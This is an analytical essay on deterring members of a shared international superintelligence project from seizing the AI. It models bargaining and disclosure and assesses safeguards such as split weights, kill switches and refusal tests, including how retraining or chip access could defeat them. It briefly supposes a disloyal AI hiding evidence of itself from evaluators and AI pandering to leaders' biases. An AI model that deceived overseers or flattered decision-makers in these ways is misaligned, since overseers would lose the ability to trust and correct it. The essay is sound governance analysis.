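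Physical limits reduce the figure more reliably. If someone could get the weights only by persuading six of the nine founders to decrypt them, and each founder had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more would err would be about one in 870,000. If they all relied on the same misleading report, that chance could still be 5%.

A member could also correct for its own optimism. Suppose the gamble is really worth 0.42 and the nine members' estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each member then has roughly a 5% chance of putting it above 0.5, and the highest of the nine estimates will average about 0.49. A member that knew it was the most optimistic should lower its estimate by about 0.07. But it can hardly find out whether it is the most optimistic by asking its partners what they think a seizure would be worth. It can see that nobody else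 has tried, but the others may be holding back because they like their shares or because they could not take the system anyway.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online post, objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their case for conformity. This objection matters more for reversible actions. A member that wrongly holds back can usually reconsider a year later, but it may never be able to return a superintelligent AI that it wrongly seized.

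Kill switches can also be triggered by mistake. If each of nine governments could shut the project down alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, there would be a 37% chance that at least one did. That risk is probably acceptable if the machines can be restarted, but less so if the switch destroys them.

### Shared doubt and private optimism

Theories of war usually treat uncertainty as a cause of conflict, which seems to contradict the idea that doubt deters. Fearon explains how uncertainty leads to conflict with an example in which two people can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both think the odds are even, a fight is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, both expect a fight to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much.

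The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Scholars call it mutual optimism when both expect to win. Blainey attributed this optimism to national moods, patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon asked how rational leaders could disagree. He drew on John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, and concluded that each side must know something the other does not.

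The two sides could avoid war by telling each other what they know, but they have reasons not to. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to preserve the advantage of surprise. So each side has reason to disbelieve the other, even when the other is telling the truth.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how this can happen. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced its advantages, and a full explanation might have ruined its plan. The Tsar made no real concessions because his government assumed that Japan would not dare to attack, and Japan attacked even though its leaders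 doubted that they would win.

Doubt deters best when both sides share it. The table shows two equal members that value shares linearly and would each lose 0.1 by fighting.

| What the two members believe | Least that each will accept | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of winning | 40% and 40% | Yes, including on an equal split |
| Each thinks its own chance is 70% | 60% and 60% | No |
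| Both know that one would certainly win | 90% and 0% | Yes, but the weaker gets at most 10% |

Private optimism causes the fight in this example. Shared certainty prevents a fight but destroys the equal partnership, so only shared doubt protects both.

Fearon's model supports this distinction. He shows that if states dislike risk, the range of acceptable settlements grows, and some settlement would exist even if war did no damage. He also suggests that military technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may make war less attractive to states that care most about survival. Superintelligence could have this effect, as long as nobody had private reasons to expect to win.

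In a shared project, a secret loyalty would be one such reason. If a member's engineers had trained the AI to serve their own country, that member might put L at 0.95 while everyone else put it at 0.6. With d at 0.7, the gamble would be worth 0.67 to that member and 0.42 to the others. The others would wrongly think that doubt about the AI's loyalty was restraining that member.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, points out that satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. Members of a joint project can inspect the shared system, so they should disagree less about its power than rivals would. They may still disagree about what each is hiding, such as a separate model or a plan to copy the weights.

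Members that agree about their relative strength may still gamble on how much the others will tolerate. A member might be sure that the others would let it take 60% of the project, and think there was a 70% chance that they would let it take 75%. If a conflict would leave it with the equivalent of 30%, demanding 75% is worth 61.5% on average, slightly more than the safe 60%. It would then accept a 30% risk of a conflict that nobody wanted. In practice, it might start by delaying its partners' access or moving chips to sites they could not inspect.

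Private information does not make conflict certain, and most disputes between states do not end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute becomes a war is largely a matter of chance.

### The uncertain years before AGI

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest in the "pre-AGI zone", the years before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would make them fight. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the US and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer than a long, secretive one.

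Kreps mostly describes private information about rivals, so her argument gives little reason to think that members who are equally unsure about an AI they can all inspect would be drawn into conflict. It applies better to what they cannot inspect. Her case for speed also depends on moderate openness, in which governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. A joint project might provide that openness without a race.

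Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors save time by neglecting safety and security. He also expects a shorter period of uncertainty than Kreps, who assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period of doubt may end before states can settle into any stable arrangement.

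### A closing window

A member that expects its position to get worse may act despite poor odds. Say the US expects the project's permanent settlement to reduce the value of its position from 0.5 to 0.3, and that 70% of what it cares about lies after that date. Remaining in the project is then worth 0.36, because

(0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.36

A seizure worth 0.42 would be the better choice, although it would still fail more often than it succeeded.

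The other members could promise not to reduce the American share, but once they were stronger, they would have reason to break that promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and thinks it explains preventive war. In his account, a declining state attacks mainly because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misinformed, so better information about the AI would not solve the problem.

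His model has two states that bargain every year. The rising state has a chance p₁ of winning a war this year and a chance p₂ in every later year. A benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, and a war costs the declining state c. If each state cares only about its average share, the declining state should attack now if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9 and holding the whole prize for one year is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 10. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase from 40% to 50%, the declining state should attack unless war would cost it at least 5, half the value of holding the prize forever.

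The result is this extreme partly because the rising state makes all the demands and always asks for as much as the other will accept. Forethought's voting rules for major decisions would protect a declining member better, but that protection might end once one member became dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that nobody could then punish that member for breaking its agreements, so its earlier promises are worth little.

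A falling chance of success is less dangerous than a falling share. If outsiders were catching up and d would drop from 0.7 this year to 0.4 next year, the value of a seizure would fall from 0.42 to 0.24. A member with a secure share worth 0.5 would lose nothing by letting that chance pass. The drop would push a member to act sooner only if it was already tempted or expected its share to shrink as well.

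Recent research on AI and war has mostly considered attacks on rivals' projects. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), written for RAND, presents a framework of the conditions that make such attacks more likely. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the framework covers the expected change in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first mover's lead lasts.

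The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds a low probability of war overall, but also that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This matters for a shared project, which is designed to have a monopoly or something close to it. LawAI suggests that a country with AGI might be tempted to attack its rivals before they get it too. A member that saw outsiders catching up might seize the system to use it against them while the lead lasted, particularly if its partners refused to approve an attack.

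Disbelief may protect the project for a time. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the US attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. They think war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. By then, a member might believe it had only weeks to act.

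How quickly the window appears to close depends on whether small differences in position matter. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically make a country supreme. A member that believed this would have less reason to panic over a small loss of position. In April 2026, RAND proposed "AGI Rideout", a strategy of making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Leaders whose country can survive being second for a while have less reason to take desperate risks to be first.

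### Overconfident and desperate leaders

Overconfidence also compounds, because the two chances are multiplied. A leader who overrates both by a tenth, putting d at 0.77 instead of 0.7 and L at 0.66 instead of 0.6, will value the gamble at 0.51 instead of 0.42 and decide to seize. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the truth does. A government might attack because it feared that a rival's AI would soon disarm it, even if no AI could do so.

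Better advice might correct some of these errors, and Kreps hopes that AGI could provide it by forecasting how a crisis would unfold. But she accepts that trusting such forecasts too much could worsen governments' misperceptions. Brundage adds that current AI systems readily pander to human biases. A president who asked the shared AI whether a seizure would succeed might get the answer he seemed to want.

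Desperate leaders may see the odds clearly and act anyway. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because they found the alternative unacceptable. He thinks China's leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Others attribute Japan's decision to a mistake about whether the US would fight a long war. A project can reduce desperation by offering a better share, but this will not help with a leader who is wrong about the odds.

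A few leaders may like risk. Fearon compares them to a "compulsive gambler" who keeps accepting bets until he has lost his state and his position. Someone who took ten gambles, each with a 90% chance of success, would survive them all only about 35% of the time. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception. But a single seizure by such a leader might be enough to endanger a shared project.

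Cautious officials can restrain all of these leaders, but only if they have time to object. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

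## What should a shared project disclose, and what should it make certain?

Cautious officials can object to a seizure only if they have some idea of how strong the system is and what the other members are doing. A shared project has to decide how much to tell them. It could disclose four different things, which the word "openness" doesn't distinguish.

| What the project discloses | Doubt it removes | Who learns most |
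|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Whether it is strong enough for dominance | Small members, political leaders and the public, since the people running the project already know |
| How far it leads outside rivals | Whether anyone could resist or catch up | Members without large intelligence services |
| Whom it obeys | Whether it would stay loyal after a seizure | Every member, including the host of the data centres |
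| Whether members keep the rules | Whether a partner is planning a seizure or hiding a rival system | Members that fear their partners |

The project can say a lot about the system's abilities without revealing how far ahead of rivals the project is. Suppose a member learns that the system could certainly dominate anyone far behind, but thinks there is only a 75% chance that outside rivals are that far behind. Then d is 0.75 and, with L at 0.6, seizing is worth 0.45, so a member whose share is worth 0.5 holds back. If the project then proves that nobody else is close, d rises to 1 and seizing is worth 0.6, more than the member's share. An exact figure for the lead may therefore be more dangerous to publish than most test results. The founders still need the figure, because a large lead lets them slow down safely, and the US would probably have its own estimate. So it makes sense to give the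 figure to all the founders at once, but not to the public.

Proof that members follow the rules mainly reduces their fear of one another. But if every member proves that it is not secretly training a frontier model, a would-be seizer also learns that no partner has a rival system ready.

Suppose a member's d of 0.7 allows for a 10% chance that a partner has a hidden system strong enough to stop it. The member also sees a 20% chance that someone else will seize the shared system first. Sharing is worth 0.40 and seizing 0.42, so the member seizes. Now suppose inspections rule out the hidden system, which raises d to 0.78, and lower the member's estimate of the chance that another member will seize first to 5%. Seizing is now worth 0.467 and sharing 0.475, so the member narrowly prefers to share.

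Proof that the AI would follow anyone's orders could tempt someone to seize it, as in the earlier example, but proof that it would refuse to obey a seizer deters everyone.

### Monitoring that exposes too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive. An agreement needs monitoring that shows whether each state is complying, but the same monitoring may show an enemy what to attack. If even the minimum monitoring needed to prove compliance would expose too much, the states cannot agree. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the Cold War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. The inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons, for instance, wanted access to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

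Suppose a member would gain 0.3 by secretly training its own frontier model if it escaped detection, and lose 0.2 if inspectors caught it. Inspections must then have at least a 60% chance of catching it to deter it. If the agreement is worth 0.1 to each member but inspections that thorough would expose secrets worth 0.15, no member will accept them. A method that was just as likely to catch cheating but exposed secrets worth only 0.05 would make the agreement possible.

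The trade-off is milder inside a shared project than between rivals, because the members own the system together and can all inspect it. It is still serious when inspectors want to search a member's military data centres for secret training. Inspecting the shared system is also risky, because an inspector who checks its defences learns where they are weak.

Members can show some kinds of compliance without revealing capability. Inspectors could count chips and measure a site's power use, though neither would show what the chips were computing. Cryptography may help show this. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove a particular model wrote a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could use such proofs to check that a company was serving only approved models. A member of a shared project could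 similarly check that a data centre in another country was running the approved version of the AI and not a retrained one.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the researchers tested the prototype on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but generating one takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. A project could make this practical by checking only a sample. If the host had to record every reply in advance and then prove a random one in 1,000, the proofs would add less than 10% to the computing needed. A host that had used the wrong model for 3,000 replies would have about a 95% chance of getting caught.

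However, the proofs show only what some of the chips did. A host could answer recorded requests with the approved model and secretly run another model on the rest, so the members would still have to account for all the chips. The technique is also not ready for use. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the public code is an unmaintained research artifact. The technique works on a version of the model that uses exact integer arithmetic, and none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way fully matched that version's preferred output. A shared project would probably have to run the integer version of its AI from the start.

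### Who should hold the capability results?

Somebody has to hold the results the project doesn't publish. AI companies are now trying out embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said a team from METR had started work. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but says some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators therefore see the information and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, who may not see customer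 data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can often approve the research teams' members and choose which staff the teams speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though disclosure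 of that kind would do most to reassure the members of a shared project about one another.

In another project, separate from the embedded team's work, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster.

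These redactions suit a company with competitors better than a project that fears a seizure. They hide how Anthropic sped up, which a competitor wants to know, but a seizer would get those methods along with the system and mainly wants to know how powerful it is. METR could still publish that the pace had doubled, and its report also revealed that several unreleased models exist, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A shared project that copied Anthropic's rules would hide its methods from outsiders while telling its own members that the system had become more worth seizing.

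The project could instead ask its evaluators to report broad levels of capability to all the founders at once, and agree in advance which precautions each level would trigger, such as testing the kill switches. A report that tempted someone to seize the AI would then also trigger precautions that made seizure harder. Experts may disagree about the levels, so a referee would have to settle disputes. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

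It also matters who chooses the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators itself. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar weakness. Its list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority omits the choice of evaluators, so the US could apparently choose them alone. The founders could fix this by adding one line to the treaty.

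METR keeps its embedded team's work secret from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects. Evaluators for a shared project would similarly have to keep secrets from their own governments, which would be hard for serving officials. They might also have more records than they could read. Mother Jones reports that researchers investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, although they thought it had much worse judgement than people. If evaluators used the shared system to read its own records, a disloyal system could hide the evidence against itself.

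### What secrecy costs

Withholding capability results makes the project less accountable. Voters cannot judge whether their government is taking acceptable risks with a system if they don't know how powerful it is. A company's own account may also mislead them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much development was accelerating.

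Secrets also leak, and rarely to everyone at once. A project that relied on secrecy would risk the worst case in the earlier calculations, in which the likely seizer learns of the system's strength and the other members do not. This could happen if a spy passed the results to one government. Secrecy is much easier to justify for details that only an attacker needs, such as the method behind a new cyberweapon, than for the fact that the system has become powerful enough to be worth seizing.

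### Replacing doubt with a known obstacle

A project could rely less on secrecy if it made a seizure visibly futile. Obstacles require money and technology, whereas doubt costs nothing, but a good test may remove doubt, while obstacles become more convincing as people learn about them. Obstacles also deter risk-takers, who may accept a 42% chance of success but have no reason to attempt a seizure that is certain to fail. Forethought's plan contains three such obstacles.

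Developers can already write rules telling an AI to serve no single country or person, and train a model to follow them, though models do not follow their rules reliably. The AI would also need to tell a legitimate order from a seizer's. The founders could have the AI act on important orders only if six of the nine had signed them cryptographically. Such signatures exist, but a seizer with the weights could retrain the AI to act without them. The draft treaty requires models that nobody can realistically alter to make unsafe, but no known method reliably achieves this.

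Forethought proposes encrypting the weights so that only two thirds of the founders together can decrypt them, but only "if technically feasible". Splitting the key to a stored file is a solved problem. But the chips that run a model have to be able to read it, and half of those chips would be in the US. A seizer might copy the weights from a running machine without the key. Some chips can protect data while they use it, but a government that controls the building can take them apart. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout is still far too slow for a large model.

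The founders could also split the running model, with half its layers in American data centres and half in European ones, so that neither side held all the weights. Engineers already divide large models between machines. Distance would be the main difficulty, because a model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each would require a round trip across the Atlantic. If that took 70 milliseconds, a single conversation could not run faster than about 14 tokens a second. This would be tolerable for many uses, since the data centres could handle many conversations at once, but it would seriously hinder AI research. A seizer might also rebuild the missing half for less than it would cost to train a whole model.

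**Spreading the data centres among the members** needs no new technology, only money and suitable sites. It leaves the other members with half the chips and their own copy of the AI to counter a seizure, though it doesn't prevent one. The 1946 American plan for atomic plants took the same approach.

Kill switches would strengthen this obstacle, but a switch that only cuts the power is of little use once the host's soldiers control the site. Chips that stop working unless the founders keep renewing a licence would be harder to defeat. If the licence lasted a week, the seized chips would stop within a week if the other members did nothing, so those members would not have to agree on a response. Researchers have proposed such hardware, but nobody yet uses it on anything near the necessary scale.

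So today, only the dispersed data centres would reliably obstruct a determined host. The other two would still delay a seizure and make it less likely to succeed.

### Refusal deters only those who believe in it

Suppose the shared AI would certainly refuse to serve a seizer, but one member doesn't know this and puts L at 0.6. If a test raises that member's d to 0.9, the member will value a seizure at 0.54 and attempt one, although it is bound to fail. The member will then lose its share, and the others may lose the project.

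If the project had convinced that member that L was at most 0.2, well below its threshold, no test of the system's power could have tempted it to attempt a seizure. A small founder with a threshold of 0.019 would also hold back unless its d was above 9.5%. This suggests that the project should demonstrate the AI's refusal before publishing evidence that the AI is very powerful. Once the members believe that the AI will not serve a seizer, it is much less dangerous for them to learn how strong it is.

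A convincing demonstration would have to include attempts to retrain the AI. Suppose it refuses a seizer 95% of the time, but hurried retraining can overcome a refusal half the time. L is then about 0.53:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.5) = 0.525

A member certain of dominance would still seize the system. If retraining worked only 10% of the time, L would be about 0.15. In this example, making the AI resistant to retraining matters much more than raising the refusal rate from 95% to 100%.

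Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies here, because a member that helps test the AI's refusal may learn how to overcome it. Each founder could propose attacks for the evaluators to carry out, and members would learn only whether any attack had worked. But a member might not believe a bare "no", and if an attack succeeded, everyone would learn that the AI was vulnerable.

The project can't solve this by publishing only good results. If members know that a test took place and hear no result, they will guess that the AI failed. The project would do better to test each model while it is too weak to be worth seizing, and to agree that no model gets more computing power until it passes. A failure would then delay the project without giving anyone a reason to seize the model.

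Even a long series of passed tests might not show whether the AI would refuse a seizer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings outside those tested. This uncertainty is less of a problem because the project only has to bring the seizer's estimate well below the threshold, not prove that the AI would always refuse.

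### Why agree early?

These obstacles are easier to agree on before anyone knows who would benefit from removing them, because leaders who might one day be the victims of a coup want safeguards against one. Bostrom has argued that parties should commit to sharing the benefits of superintelligence before they know who will develop it. Forethought similarly says in its report on AI-enabled coups that, from behind a "veil of ignorance", even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections.

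Suppose three equal members value shares linearly, and one of them will later be able to seize the system with an 80% chance of success. Before they know which one, each has a one in three chance of being that member, so a project without safeguards is worth at most about 0.27 to each. A project with perfect safeguards is worth 0.33 to each, so all three will vote for the safeguards. Once one member knows it has the opportunity, seizing is worth 0.8 to it, so it will oppose the same safeguards.

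Under Forethought's plan, the participating countries already have a good idea which of them might be tempted to seize the AI. The US knows that it would host half the data centres, and nobody expects New Zealand to attempt a seizure. An American president might still support the safeguards for fear that a domestic faction or a successor would seize the system. American officials also don't know whether they will be in office when it becomes powerful, which gives them a reason to constrain whoever is.

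Forethought compares a scenario in which American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet with one in which they take an intelligence explosion seriously. It thinks they are more likely to create an international project in the second, because they would make much larger sacrifices for it and other countries could make more serious threats. But leaders who understand what the AI could do will also bargain harder over who can take control of it. The best time to agree may be a short period when governments believe the stakes are very high but still can't tell who will come out ahead.

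### Would the host accept the safeguards and keep them?

The US might refuse to pay for an AI that could disobey its president. American officials could reasonably worry that the AI would stop working during a war because it mistook a lawful order for a seizure. A host is more likely to accept a narrow rule, under which the AI follows the host's lawful orders in most matters but refuses to help anyone lock out the other founders, remove its safeguards or attack a member. The AI could also refuse by stopping work rather than resisting, which would make a mistaken refusal less dangerous. Even then, the US might prefer to develop AGI alone.

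A host that accepts the safeguards may remove them later. Forethought's report on coups acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it proposes. The US could use its control of everyday decisions to replace the security staff one year, keep a version of the AI without safeguards "for research" the next, and delay repairs to the kill switches after that. None of these steps would look like a seizure, but together they could raise L from 0.2 to 0.6.

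Forethought replies that some protections, such as technically enforced terms of service, are beyond one party's power to remove. Leaders may also never seriously consider taking power unless they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that prevent the opportunity may also prevent the ambition. This reply is more convincing if someone is watching for gradual changes. Evaluators on a six-week contract to study one model would probably miss them, but evaluators with lasting access could report each weakened safeguard to all the founders while the host was still too weak to ignore the founders' objections.
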